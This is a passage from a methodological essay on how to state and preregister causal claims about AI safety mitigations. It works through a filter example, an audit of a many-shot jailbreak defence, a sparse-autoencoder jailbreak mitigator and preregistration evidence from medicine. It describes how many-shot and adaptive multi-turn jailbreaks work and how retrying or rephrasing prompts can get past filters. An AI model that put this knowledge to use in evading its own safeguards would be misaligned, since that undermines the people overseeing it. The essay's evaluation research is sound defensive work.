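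| Assumptions | (1) The judge makes the same errors in both conditions. (2) Users don't change what they ask. (3) One user's outcome doesn't depend on other users' filters. | (1) The relabelled answers. (2) None. (3) None. |

Because the evaluator ran the same prompts in both conditions, the results form pairs:

| | Harmful with filter | Harmless with filter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful without filter | 30 | 50 | 80 |
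| Harmless without filter | 10 | 1,910 | 1,920 |
| Total | 40 | 1,960 | 2,000 |

For each prompt, let D be the outcome without the filter minus the outcome with it. D is 1 for 50 prompts, −1 for 10 and 0 for the rest. Its mean is

(50 − 10) / 2,000 = 0.020

which is a fall of 2.0 percentage points. The mean of D² is 60/2,000 = 0.030, so the variance of D is 0.030 − 0.020² = 0.0296. The standard error of the mean is therefore

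√(0.0296 / 2,000) = 0.0038

or about 0.38 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 1.2 to 2.8 points. An evaluator who published only the totals would force readers to treat the two conditions as separate samples, and they would get a wider interval of 0.9 to 3.1. In relative terms the filter halved harmful answers, with an interval from about 35% to 62%.

On the 10 prompts in the bottom-left cell, the model happened to answer harmfully only when the filter was on. The filter can't have caused this harm, because it only blocks answers. The difference arose because the evaluator generated a new answer in each condition, as the "held fixed" row shows. If the evaluator had stored the unfiltered answers and run the filter on those, as Cognetti and Krishnamachari did, the cell would have contained zero, and the same 2.0-point fall would have had an interval of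 1.4 to 2.6.

### What an outcome model adds

The paired difference measures how much harm decreased on these prompts, but not how the filter reduced it. A logistic mixed model like the one Keller and colleagues demonstrated can represent the different ways the filter could have done so. If pᵢ(a) is again the probability of a harmful answer to prompt i in condition a, its log-odds are μ + uᵢ without the filter and μ + uᵢ + τ + vᵢ with it, where τ is the filter's typical effect and vᵢ is how far its effect on prompt i departs from τ. The model also assumes that, for a given prompt, the answers in the two conditions are independent draws.

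The simplest version sets every vᵢ to zero, so the filter multiplies each prompt's odds of harm by the same factor, e^τ. We can estimate that factor from the pairs. A prompt is harmful only with the filter with probability pᵢ(1) × (1 − pᵢ(0)), and harmful only without it with probability pᵢ(0) × (1 − pᵢ(1)). Dividing the first probability by the second gives the odds with the filter over the odds without it, which is e^τ for every prompt. The estimate is therefore 10/50 = 0.2. In this version, the filter cuts the odds of harm on every prompt by 80%, although the total number of harmful answers only halved.

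These two figures are compatible if the harm is concentrated in a few prompts. Suppose about 107 of the 2,000 prompts are vulnerable, each drawing a harmful answer 75% of the time without the filter and 37.5% of the time with it, and the rest never do. The odds of a harmful answer on each vulnerable prompt then fall from 3 to 0.6, and the expected counts match the table.

But another explanation fits equally well. The filter might catch every harmful answer to half of the vulnerable prompts and miss every harmful answer to the other half, perhaps because they use slang that it doesn't recognise. The vᵢ would then vary widely, but the expected counts would still be 30, 50 and 10.

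The difference matters when users retry a prompt. With ten attempts per prompt, the first kind of filter would let through at least one harmful answer on 106 of the 107 vulnerable prompts, so it would give almost no protection. The second kind would still protect half of them completely. An evaluator could tell the two apart by running each prompt several times, but not by adding more prompts. With five runs per prompt and the filter on, about 10% of the vulnerable prompts would produce no harmful answer if the filter were the first kind, and 50% if it were the second.

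Evaluators who write the model down can therefore see which further data to collect, and readers can see what was left out. This model has no term for users who rephrase their requests or share a workaround, and the statement lists both as assumptions without evidence.

### Auditing a published claim

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a defence called SafeEnd cut the average attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 76.7% to 2.8%. In a many-shot jailbreak, the attacker fills the prompt with examples of harmful questions and compliant answers before asking the real question. SafeEnd adds one more example, a harmful request and a refusal, after that question.

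Cro and colleagues sorted each attribute of a trial's estimand into "stated", "inferable" or "not inferable". The same scheme works here.

| Field | Stated | Inferable | Not inferable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitigation | The exact example and its position | – | How it fits into each model's chat template |
| Comparator | The same model without a defence; five other defences | – | – |
| Held fixed | Model weights | – | Sampling settings, system prompt |
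| Target population | Two benchmarks, HarmBench and AdvBench | – | Number of prompts and how the researchers chose them |
| Attacker and budget | Four attack methods | – | Retries; whether the attacks ran afresh against the defended model |
| Outcome and judge | Harmful according to the classifier LlamaGuard-3 | – | The judge's accuracy on these outputs |
| Aggregation | – | Equal weight for each of eight combinations of attack and benchmark | Whether one success in several attempts counts |
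| Summary measure | Success rates and the difference in points | – | Uncertainty |
| Assumptions | Possible classifier errors; need for more adaptive attackers | – | Size or direction of the resulting bias |

This report is fairly complete by the standards of the field. It also reports over-refusal, which hardly changed (from 9.0% to 9.2% on XSTest for Llama). Chen and colleagues have released their code, which may settle some of the entries in the last column.

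Two of the stated numbers are inconsistent, however. Llama's eight success rates with SafeEnd average 2.3%, not 2.8%, although its other averages match the table. That discrepancy is trivial, but the second is larger. The main results are supposed to use 32 harmful examples per prompt, and they give Qwen2.5-7B a success rate of 39.5% without a defence. In a later experiment, its rate was 22.0% with 32 examples and reached 39.5% only with 256. SafeEnd's reduction for Qwen at 32 examples could therefore be about 20 points rather than 36.

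The missing fields are hard to infer from the reported results. The undefended success rates for Llama on HarmBench are all multiples of 0.5%, which would fit 200 prompts with one attempt each. But the rate with SafeEnd is 4.2%, which 200 single attempts could not produce.

The most important gap is in the attacker's row. In two of the four attacks, Crescendo and X-teaming, the attacker normally reacts to the model's replies over a conversation. SafeEnd reduced both to 0.0% on all four models tested. If the attacker reacted to the defended model's replies, this result is impressive evidence. If the researchers replayed conversations that had worked on the undefended model, the result is the fixed-strategy effect, and an attacker who responds to SafeEnd might do much better.

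The harmful examples in the attacks also all begin with "How can I", as does SafeEnd's own example, so the defence might work less well against attackers who phrase their examples differently. Chen and colleagues show that SafeEnd's example works much better at the end of the prompt, where it lowers one attack success rate from 63.5% to 4.2%, than at the start, where it lowers the rate to 58.0%. Testing a harmless question and answer at the end as a placebo would show how much of the larger drop comes from the refusal and how much from interrupting the pattern.

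They do offer an explanation of why SafeEnd works, which is a kind of outcome model. They say the harmful examples shift the model's activations on the attacker's question, much as training on those examples would, and the refusal shifts them back. Because they wrote this as an equation, a reader can find a problem with it. In models such as Llama and Qwen, the activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. An example placed after the question therefore can't change the activations at the question, though it can change those from which the model generates its answer. The measured reduction doesn't depend on this explanation, but any prediction about new attacks would.

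Even so, SafeEnd probably had some effect on the attacks tested, because a fall from 77% to 2% or 3% is too large for sampling error or ordinary judge errors to explain. The paper leaves uncertain how much protection would remain against people who know about the defence.

### The argument for explicit statements

The case for asking authors to do this has five premises:

1. The size of a mitigation's effect, and sometimes its direction, depends on the comparator, the prompts, the attacker, the judge and the counting rule.
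2. Reasonable authors choose differently, and the results differ enough to change decisions.
3. Readers often can't work out the choices from an ordinary paper.
4. Authors know what they chose, or can find out cheaply.
5. Authors should supply information that readers need, if it is cheap for the authors and unavailable elsewhere.

It follows that authors should state these choices.

The first premise is true by the definition of an effect. The timeouts above are enough to show the second, since one set of logs gave a fall of 2.0 points, a fall of 2.3 and a rise of 2.6. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) provides evidence from real evaluations. On one leaderboard, experts' labels put Claude 3.7 Sonnet first, while a language model judge put GPT-4o first. On another, Huang stated a target population, an uncertainty rule and the smallest difference that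 would matter, and found that 39 of the 45 pairs among the top ten systems were too close or too uncertain to rank. Huang warns that even the clear differences don't identify causal effects, because the systems differ in many ways at once.

The best evidence for the third premise comes from medicine. Cro and colleagues reviewed 255 randomised trials published in 2020 in six leading journals. None stated every attribute of its estimand. Statisticians could work out the full estimand from the methods in 117 of them (46%), and readers without statistical training would presumably manage fewer. In one skin disease trial, the statistical model estimated what would have happened if nobody had stopped treatment or needed rescue medication, even though the analysis included every patient, which suggests an effect in routine practice. Among 24 trials in which some patients died, 19 estimated the effect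 as if nobody had died.

The fourth premise is the weakest. The evaluator of a filter can fill in most of the page from the configuration file, but a developer who removed documents from the training data may not know what the model would have been like with them. Many authors have also never decided which users their claim covers. In either case, they can still write "unknown", which takes no effort and still informs readers.

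This conclusion only requires authors to state their assumptions, not to show that they are true. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that regulation should require AI developers to list and justify the assumptions behind their safety evaluations, with review by outside experts, and that development should stop if the justification is inadequate. It focuses on tests for dangerous capabilities, which assume, among other things, that evaluators have considered every route to harm and drawn out the model's full abilities. It argues that many of these assumptions can't currently be justified, especially for AI systems that act autonomously. An author who states the assumption "users don't change what they ask" and lists the evidence for it as "none" would meet the requirement proposed here, but not the one in *Declare and Justify*.

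### Three objections

Running the same model on the same prompts with and without a filter makes the comparator clear, but does not by itself make the rest of the estimand clear. All 255 trials in the review by Cro and colleagues were randomised, yet the question being studied was unclear in more than half of them. SafeEnd likewise has a clear comparator but an unclear attacker.

A more serious worry is that a formal statement can look more precise than it is. Authors may fill in the page badly, and readers may still trust them more for filling it in. *Are estimands being correctly used?* (Clark, Wicentowski and colleagues, 2025) gives this worry some support. The researchers searched 29,212 applications for UK clinical trials and found 81 that tried to define an estimand. The number rose from about 3 a year before the draft of ICH's rules appeared to 23 in the year after the final version,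 but the proportion that defined it correctly hardly changed. In 43% of the 81, applicants described the population as whichever patients would end up in the analysis, which confuses the target with the method. In 15, applicants considered what would happen if patients stayed on treatment, but in 11 of those they didn't explain how that would come about. People who use the rules were still asking for guidance six years after the final version. *Questions to ICH E9 WG* (2025) raises the question of whether an estimand must include every conceivable intercurrent event or only the relevant ones.

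A template alone probably won't make researchers think more clearly, but it does make their mistakes easier to find. Clark and colleagues could count the protocols with the wrong population only because the researchers had written a population down. The "evidence" column also helps, because an author who has to write "none" three times is unlikely to seem very precise. A completed template will still mislead readers who treat it as a sign of quality.

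Finally, some details, such as a filter's exact threshold or a list of the prompts that got past it, would help someone trying to defeat the filter. Barnett and Thiergart say developers should publish their assumptions only if doing so is safe, and shouldn't alert malicious actors to new ways of causing harm. But most of the page isn't sensitive. An attacker would probably not benefit from learning the comparator, the number of attempts per prompt or the judge's error rates. The developer can publish those and show the rest to an outside reviewer. MLCommons similarly publishes its method but keeps its attack prompts private. Other readers then have to trust the reviewer on the hidden fields.

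### What existing guidance asks for

Guidance for AI evaluators covers measurement better than causal comparison. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced NIST AI 800-2 in January 2026, a voluntary draft guide to setting objectives, choosing benchmarks, running tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

*Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on that draft. The network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the US, the UK and Japan. They ask evaluators to define what they are measuring, record the sampling settings, and say whether the model's safeguards were on or off and why. Evaluators should also check automated judges against human labels, report uncertainty, and explain how they combine repeated attempts. They should tune the test on different items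 from those used for the final results, which would be equally sensible for a developer who adjusts a filter's threshold.

These cover the outcome, judge, aggregation and part of the "held fixed" row. But the document excludes tests of safeguards, tests of how models tend to behave, and the interpretation of results. An evaluator could follow all of it without naming a comparator or an attacker. The network notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes somewhat further by requiring evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (roughly, that the result is right for the test) and external validity (roughly, that the result holds outside the test).

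The existing checklist closest to the one-page statement comes from medicine. *Target Trial Emulation and the TARGET Guideline* describes a 21-item checklist from 2025 for observational studies. Authors who follow it specify each component of the trial they would have liked to run, explain how they matched it in their data, and state the key assumptions behind a causal interpretation. A version for AI mitigations would need to add the attacker's budget and the judge's errors in each condition.

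## What would preregistering the counterfactual require?

A developer could fill in every row of a one-page statement after seeing the results, choosing the comparator, judge and counting rule that made the reduction look largest. The statement would be accurate, but readers couldn't tell how many alternatives the developer had tried. Preregistration addresses this problem by having researchers deposit a time-stamped plan of their hypotheses, methods and analysis before they see any results. To preregister the counterfactual, they also have to specify which comparison the causal claim will rest on and which result would count against it.

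### Why cheap reruns make selective reporting easy

Suppose a developer can set a mitigation to any of 20 strengths, but the model gives harmful answers to 20% of prompts at every strength. If the developer tests each strength on a different sample of 200 prompts, the measured rates vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points, and the lowest of the 20 is about 14.7% on average. The developer could then report, in good faith, that the mitigation at this strength cut harmful outputs by a quarter, even though the rate on new prompts would be about 20%.

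Testing 20 doses of a drug would take years, but testing 20 strengths of a mitigation may take an afternoon. The economist John Horton and colleagues have argued that it is hard to see the benefit of preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro (2026) draws the opposite conclusion in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*. High costs used to limit how many versions of an experiment a researcher could try, and without those costs, something else has to set the limit. Publishing the code doesn't help much, because others can repeat the reported run but can't see the runs the researcher abandoned.

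Vaccaro illustrates the danger with a simulation about anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number influence a later estimate. To see whether language models do the same, Vaccaro combined nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers:

9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 specifications

For each specification, Vaccaro calculated an index that is zero if the anchor has no effect and positive if the anchor pulls estimates towards itself. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, with some above 1. A researcher could therefore report human-like anchoring, no anchoring or reverse anchoring, and support any of these findings with a "robustness check" on a few models that happened to agree.

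Some of that spread is probably real, because models and questions differ, and Vaccaro offers the simulation only as an illustration. But evaluators of mitigations have similar choices to make. An evaluator with four possible comparators, three sets of prompts, three attacker budgets, three judges and two ways of combining attempts has 216 ways to report on one mitigation.

### Tuning a mitigation on its own test

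Many mitigations have a setting that trades safety against usefulness, and somebody has to choose it. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence called CC-Delta. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's activations as many features, only a few of which are active at a time. CC-Delta finds features that change when a jailbreak surrounds a harmful request, and shifts them back as the model answers. Its two settings are how many features to shift and how strongly to shift them.

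Assogba and colleagues split 808 harmful requests into a training half and a test half, and applied 12 jailbreaks to each. They identified the features using five of the jailbreaks on the training half, so that step was separate from the test. For the two settings, they chose the combination with the highest safety score within each limit on lost usefulness, but they report no separate data for this choice. They used "validation data" to choose which layer of the model to alter, but describe only a training half and a test half. Readers therefore can't tell whether the published safety scores are the same ones used to choose the settings.

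If the settings were chosen using the test scores, those scores are somewhat too high, but probably not by much. The test half has 404 requests, each in 12 versions, so the standard error of a safety score is at most about 2.5 points. Different settings tested on the same prompts also share much of their random error, which reduces the bias further. When usefulness could drop by at most 10 points, CC-Delta scored 13.1 points higher than CAA, a rival steering method, on Qwen and 6.7 points higher on Llama. Selection is unlikely to explain those gaps, but it might explain the 0.4-point gap on the larger of two Gemma models, especially since CC-Delta had two settings to tune and CAA had one.

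The usual remedy is to add a third set of requests, so that researchers learn the features on one set, choose the settings on another and measure the effect once on the last. A registration can give the rule and the data the developer will use to choose a mitigation's final strength, without naming the strength itself.

### PREP-Eval

Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, set out a general protocol for AI evaluations, with registration halfway through its six phases:

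1. Goals and objectives. The evaluators state the purpose, identify the system and define success.
2. Evaluation design. They choose methods and specify the analysis.
3. Project plan. They settle the timeline and resources, then deposit the whole plan in a time-stamped repository.
4. Data collection. They run pilots, adjust the protocol if necessary, and then run the full test.
5. Data analysis. They carry out the planned analysis and check its assumptions.
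6. Conclusions and review. They write a final report that explains every departure from the registered plan.

The pilots come after registration, so any change they prompt goes on record. Carro and colleagues allow private or public registration but favour public, because it deters researchers from registering a study they have already run. Reviewers may ask for changes to the plan, which a researcher who has already finished the study can't easily make.

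The protocol leaves the counterfactual largely to the evaluator. Evaluators may aim to compare two systems, but none of the tasks in its six phases involves naming a comparator or justifying the choice. Carro and colleagues also organise the plan around an "estimator", their term for the main result. A developer could specify in detail how to calculate a drop in attack success without saying which users or attackers the drop is supposed to apply to.

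### Vaccaro's template

Vaccaro's template is for experiments that treat AI agents as participants, and it goes into more detail about the model. Researchers first record the exact version, the sampling settings, the limits on tokens and retries, and the full text of every prompt. They disclose their pilot tests, including how many prompts they tried and which models they used. They then separate the analyses that will test a hypothesis from the exploratory ones. For each hypothesis, they specify the main outcome, the statistical test, the rule for interpreting it, the judge's version and prompt, and the treatment of refusals and malformed answers. If they plan to check several models or wordings, they list them all in advance and report them all afterwards. Finally, they say what data they will share and confirm that data collection hasn't begun.

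A developer who completed this template for both conditions would specify most of the comparison in advance. The main gap is that an adaptive attacker writes new prompts in response to the model, so the full set of prompts can't be registered beforehand. The template also doesn't require the developer to argue that the comparison condition is what users would otherwise have had.

### Registering for the next model

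Neither of these plans can stop researchers from running the experiment first and registering it afterwards. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, avoid this problem by using a model that nobody outside its developer can run yet. Researchers finalise their procedure on current models, then register it with a rule precise enough for an outsider to decide whether any new model qualifies. When the first eligible model comes out, they run the registered analysis on it.

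The protocol is meant to prevent p-hacking, in which a researcher tries different analyses until one gives the desired result. Thomas and colleagues tested it on two labelling tasks where they knew there was no effect to find. In one, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was written by AI, and labelling at least 3% of them "AI" counted as a hack. In the other, models compared food diaries from 100 pairs of consecutive days. The second day had fewer calories about half the time, and a result of at least 53% counted as a hack. Across 20 models and 11 configurations of prompts and settings, 17 of 23 hacks in the first task and 32 of 44 in the second failed on the next model. Thomas and colleagues also registered their own experiment, and 6 of the 7 configurations that had hacked the previous model failed on the next one.

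These figures are less impressive when compared with the base rate. In the diary task, about 24% of all usable combinations of model and configuration crossed the threshold. A configuration that had crossed it on one model crossed it on the next 27% of the time, so knowing about a previous hack gave almost no help in predicting the next. Most of those hacks were probably luck (random guessing on 100 pairs would reach 53% about 31% of the time), and any fresh test would have exposed that. In the review task, 12% of all combinations crossed the threshold, compared with 26% of those that had crossed it on the previous model, which suggests that some configurations had a lasting bias. The protocol would not reliably remove such a bias. For example, a judge that mistakes apologetic answers for safe ones will probably do so with the next model too.

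The wait would have been short, with a median of 10.3 days for someone registering on a random day in the period studied. In the diary task, Thomas and colleagues also added real effects of known size, and a test on the next model detected them about as often as a repeat test on the same model.

The protocol suits mitigations that a developer can move to a new model, such as a filter or a system prompt. The study then compares the new model with and without the mitigation, and estimates the mitigation's effect on the next eligible model. The protocol doesn't suit a claim that safety training improved one particular model, because that model's successor is a different system. It also offers much less protection when an AI company tests its own models, since the company can use them for months before anyone else.

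### What the registration has to fix

None of the three proposals includes everything needed to preregister a mitigation claim, but together they include most of it. The table below shows what a developer might register before testing whether new safety training reduces a model's help with phishing.

| Field | Example entry | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Comparator | The checkpoint from just before the safety training, identified by its hash, with the same system prompt and settings | Choosing the weakest of several baselines |
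| Prompts | 1,140 phishing requests that an outside group writes and releases after registration | Tuning the training on the test |
| Attacker's budget | One named attack program, with 20 attempts per request and a fresh search against each model | Searching harder against the comparator |
| Judge | One named version and rubric; people label 300 outputs from each condition | Switching to a judge that prefers the new model's style |
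| Aggregation | A request counts as harmful if any of its 20 answers does; all requests count equally | Choosing the number of attempts that gives the largest fall |
| Exclusions | Empty answers count as harmless; a failed call gets one rerun, then the request drops out of both conditions | Discarding inconvenient cases |
| Smallest effect of interest | A fall of 2 percentage points | Presenting a trivial fall as a success |
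| Result against the claim | A 95% interval for the fall that lies entirely below 2 points | Calling a failed test inconclusive |

If the comparator doesn't exist yet, the developer has to register how it will be trained: the data, the amount of training, the number of runs and the random seeds. Otherwise the developer could keep training comparators until a bad one appeared. If chance variation between training runs has a standard deviation of 3 points, reporting the worst of five comparators would add about 3.5 points to the apparent effect.

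The outside group should write new requests instead of taking them from a public benchmark, which the model may have been trained on. In the entry for the judge, the developer should also state what it will do if human labels show that the judge's error rates differ between the two conditions, such as correcting each condition's rate separately.

Developers may find the last row the hardest to fill in. *PRML* (2026), a funding proposal from the Estonian company Falsify OÜ for a tool that time-stamps evaluation plans, reports a check of 29 case studies from an AI assurance programme in Singapore. The programme asks participants to publish their pass thresholds, but readers could work out the decision rule in only three of the studies.

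### How many prompts?

The smallest effect of interest determines the size of the test. If p₀ and p₁ are the harmful rates without and with the mitigation, the number of independent prompts needed in each arm is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect. For a fall from 4% to 2%,

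n = 7.85 × (0.0384 + 0.0196) / 0.0004 ≈ 1,140

This figure is sensitive to the design:

| Design | Prompts per arm |
|---|---|
| Fall from 4% to 2%, perfect judge, independent prompts | 1,140 |
| Fall from 4% to 3% instead | 5,300 |
| Judge that catches 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones | 3,800 |
| Ten wordings of each request, with a correlation of 0.3 between their outcomes | 4,200 |
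| Filter applied to stored answers, so it can only remove harm | 400, the same ones in both arms |

The imperfect judge more than triples the number because the measured fall, from 8.4% to 6.7%, would be smaller and noisier. Using ten wordings of each request multiplies the number by 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The number in the last row is much lower because each prompt serves as its own comparison. Using the same prompts in both conditions usually lowers the number for safety training too, but by less, because the model writes new answers.

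A test that is large enough to support a claim may still be too small to refute it. If the mitigation does nothing, the harmful rate would be 4% in both arms. With 1,140 prompts per arm, the interval would extend 1.6 points either side of the observed fall. It would lie entirely below 2 points, and so refute the claim, only about 68% of the time. The developer would need about 1,500 prompts per arm to raise that chance to 80%.

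### Trial runs before registration

Vaccaro acknowledges that a dishonest researcher can explore widely, register only the version that worked, and lie about the pilots, but answers that a signed record makes lying riskier, particularly if the researcher also has to share raw outputs. This gives honest researchers a reason to keep better notes, but it doesn't let a reader verify anything.

Making secret trials useless is more effective. If an outside group holds the test prompts and releases them only after the registration's timestamp, the developer can't have run the test before registering it. The developer can still run as many trials as it likes on its own prompts, which is ordinary tuning. But each set of prompts works for only one test, because the developer sees the prompts when it runs them. The group also needs enough expertise to write realistic attacks and enough independence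 from the developer not to share them early. When the group tests a model through a company's servers, the company might record the prompts.

A developer could also register 20 different plans and publish only the one that succeeded. Thomas and colleagues point out that AsPredicted, a registration website, flags and blocks near-duplicates, and that the Open Science Framework makes every registration public after an embargo. These safeguards work less well if the developer spreads the plans across several registries or files them under different names.

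### Retired models and revised mitigations

A company may withdraw the comparator before the study ends, or change it without changing its name. Vaccaro recommends recording the version and the date of access, and archiving every input and output. Researchers can then apply a better judge to the old answers years later. But they can't use the archive to search for new attacks on the old model, so they can't measure an adapted effect for the comparator. For that, someone has to keep the model itself. An outside body could hold a copy of the weights, though companies may be reluctant to agree. The registration can at least require evaluators to run both conditions over the same days and say what they will do if the comparator disappears. Ending the study early and reporting it as incomplete is better than substituting another model after seeing some of the results.

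The mitigation may also change during the test. If the developer finds a serious flaw halfway through, it should fix the product immediately, but the remaining prompts would then test a different mitigation. Vaccaro's template allows for staged designs, in which researchers register the rules for changing course. A developer might register that if a filter blocks more than 5% of harmless pilot prompts, it will raise the filter's threshold by a stated amount and start again on a second, unseen batch. Each restart gives a useless mitigation another chance to succeed by luck. If that chance is 2.5% for each batch, the chance over three batches is about 7%, so the registration should limit restarts and the report should include all of them.

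The developer cannot foresee other changes, and can only disclose and explain them. *PRML* did this when it changed its own plans. The project had said it would stop seeking money if no established evaluation framework adopted its tool by 1 December 2026. In August it moved the deadline to 1 February 2027 and added other ways to pass, such as a single paid contract. It marked the change as a correction and gave its reasons, so readers can see that the test became easier and decide how much that matters.

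### Dangerous details and trade secrets

Some registrations would contain attack methods that could help criminals, or training recipes that a company wants to keep from its competitors. A sealed registration can establish the date of a plan without revealing its contents. The developer puts the plan through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing a single letter of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the string. The developer publishes the string with an independent timestamp. Later it publishes the plan, or shows it to a reviewer, who recomputes the string and checks that it matches. (A very short plan should include some random text, because otherwise an outsider could guess its contents and test each guess against the string.)

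The tool described in *PRML* does this for a file with nine fields, including the metric, the dataset and the pass threshold. Its maker says that it doesn't prove the result is correct but "proves the bar was locked first". That is slightly too strong, because *PRML* also says that the tool can't yet connect the plan to evidence from the run. The timestamp shows when the plan existed, but readers still have to trust the developer about when the test took place. They wouldn't have to if the test used prompts that an outside group released after the timestamp, or a model that came out after it.

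Sealing also hides weak plans, because nobody can object to a poor comparator until the developer opens the file. A developer who doesn't like the result may never open the file. A registry could reduce this problem by publishing how many sealed plans each developer has filed and requiring an outcome for each by a set date.

Few evaluators do any of this yet. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines public information about AI evaluations into standard records. It leaves commitments made before a run to separate preregistration systems, because forms that ask evaluators for unpublished information tend to go unused. According to *PRML*, the preregistration field was empty for practically all of the 635 benchmarks in these records, which is unsurprising because the median benchmark had only 10.7% of its documentation filled in.

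### Preregistration at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute tests companies' models, sometimes before their release, and plans these evaluations in advance. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains that staff write, review and approve both the experiments and a draft of the report before they get access to the model. The institute says this "amounts to 'preregistration'". The plan covers the background and risk models, the tasks, baselines and scoring, the analysis, and the headline statements the staff expect to make.

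The Institute's main reason is that companies often want to release a model soon. Staff therefore do as much of the work as possible before testing begins, which leaves time for research directors and outside advisers to check it. Carro and colleagues say their protocol is poorly suited to very short timelines, a problem the Institute avoids by finishing the plan in advance.

The plan leaves the final prompts, set-up and settings open. After getting access, staff follow its guidelines as they experiment with prompts, tools and jailbreaks to find out what the model can do. They tune on one set of tasks and test on another to avoid overestimating the model's abilities. The same arrangement would suit the attacker in a mitigation study. Evaluators can't register the prompts that an adaptive attacker will write, but they can register the attacker's budget, the tasks it may practise on and the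 separate tasks used for the final test.

The Institute's practice differs from the registration outlined above in two ways. It compares a model with people or other leading models, which helps show how capable the model is, but a mitigation claim needs a comparison with the same system without the mitigation. The Institute also describes approving plans internally rather than depositing them publicly with a time stamp. Internal approval may be enough for its own staff and the governments it advises, but outside readers can't compare the published results with the original plan.

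## Does preregistration make causal claims more reliable?

Researchers in medicine, psychology and economics took up preregistration before AI evaluators did, and several teams have checked whether it improved published results. The claim that preregistration makes findings more reliable is itself causal, because it compares what researchers reported after registering with what they would have reported otherwise. Almost all of the evidence is observational, since registration was not assigned at random.

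### Heart trials before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Investigators registered none of the 30 trials published before 2000 ahead of publication, but they did so for all 25 later trials. Registration required them to declare a primary outcome, which would be the basis for the trial's main claim. The share of trials that found a significant benefit on that outcome fell from 57% in the earlier group to 8% in the later one.

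This comparison assumes that, without registration, the later trials would have succeeded as often as the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin looked for other explanations for the fall in success. Tougher comparators don't explain it, since 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo. But routine heart care had improved, which may have reduced how much new treatments could help. Kaplan and Irvin say their design doesn't allow causal conclusions.

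The outcomes changed too. Many early trials measured intermediate signs such as blood pressure or the thickness of an artery wall, while most later ones counted deaths, heart attacks and other illness. Sorting the trials in Kaplan and Irvin's tables by type of outcome suggests that this explains little of the fall:

| Trials with a significant benefit | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
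|---|---|---|
| Primary outcome was death or illness | 7 of 14 | 1 of 21 |
| Primary outcome was an intermediate sign | 10 of 16 | 1 of 4 |
| All trials | 17 of 30 | 2 of 25 |

The timing is a bigger problem for the claim that registration caused the fall. ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry, opened in February 2000, but 18 of the 25 later trials had begun before that year, and only one of those 18 found a benefit. Registration came too late to influence the design of these trials, so if it caused the fall, it probably did so by stopping investigators from switching outcomes afterwards.

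Kaplan and Irvin have some evidence that switching outcomes would have made a difference. In 12 of the 25 registered trials, investigators found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular outcome other than the primary one. If they had been free to choose the primary outcome after seeing the data, they could have claimed success in about half of the trials, close to the earlier rate. This doesn't prove that the earlier investigators chose their outcomes that way.

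*Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* provides a counterexample. It found that registered trials of new cancer drugs were as likely to favour the drug as unregistered ones, even after allowing for sample size, blinding and industry sponsorship. The paper suggests that investigators may have registered the most promising trials early, which would hide any benefit of registration.

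### Registered Reports in psychology

In a Registered Report, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before anyone collects data. *Practical routes to preregistration* explains that authors can then make only minor changes to the plan, with the editor's approval. The format is therefore meant to prevent both p-hacking and publication bias, which is journals' preference for positive results.

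*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the Registered Reports. Scheel and colleagues consider less publication bias and fewer false positives a plausible explanation. Attributing the whole difference to the format assumes that the researchers who used it would otherwise have tested equally promising hypotheses. They may instead have chosen it for ideas they doubted, since it guarantees publication whatever the results.

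A fall in positive results doesn't show that the remaining ones are more reliable. Suppose researchers test 100 hypotheses, of which 30 are true, and detect 80% of the true ones. If p-hacking also gives them positive results for 30% of the false ones, they report 45 positive results, of which 53% are correct. If preregistration cuts the false positive rate to 5%, they report about 27, of which 87% are correct.

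Now suppose there was never any p-hacking, and the false positive rate was always 5%. Researchers use Registered Reports for riskier ideas, so 30 hypotheses in 100 are true instead of 53. Positive results again fall from 45 to about 27, but the share that are correct falls from 95% to 87%. The rate of positive results alone can't distinguish these cases.

van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, tried to make the studies more comparable. They matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with unregistered ones from the same year on similar topics, and left out Registered Reports. On average, 69% of results were positive in the preregistered studies and 68% in the others. The 99% interval for the difference is wide, and would fit a rate of anything from about 55% to 79% in the preregistered studies.

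The preregistered studies had larger samples, with a median of 216 participants compared with 116. Researchers who preregistered were also more than twice as likely to have calculated how many participants they needed. Larger samples make results more reliable even if nobody was p-hacking, though conscientious researchers may be more likely to preregister and to recruit enough people.

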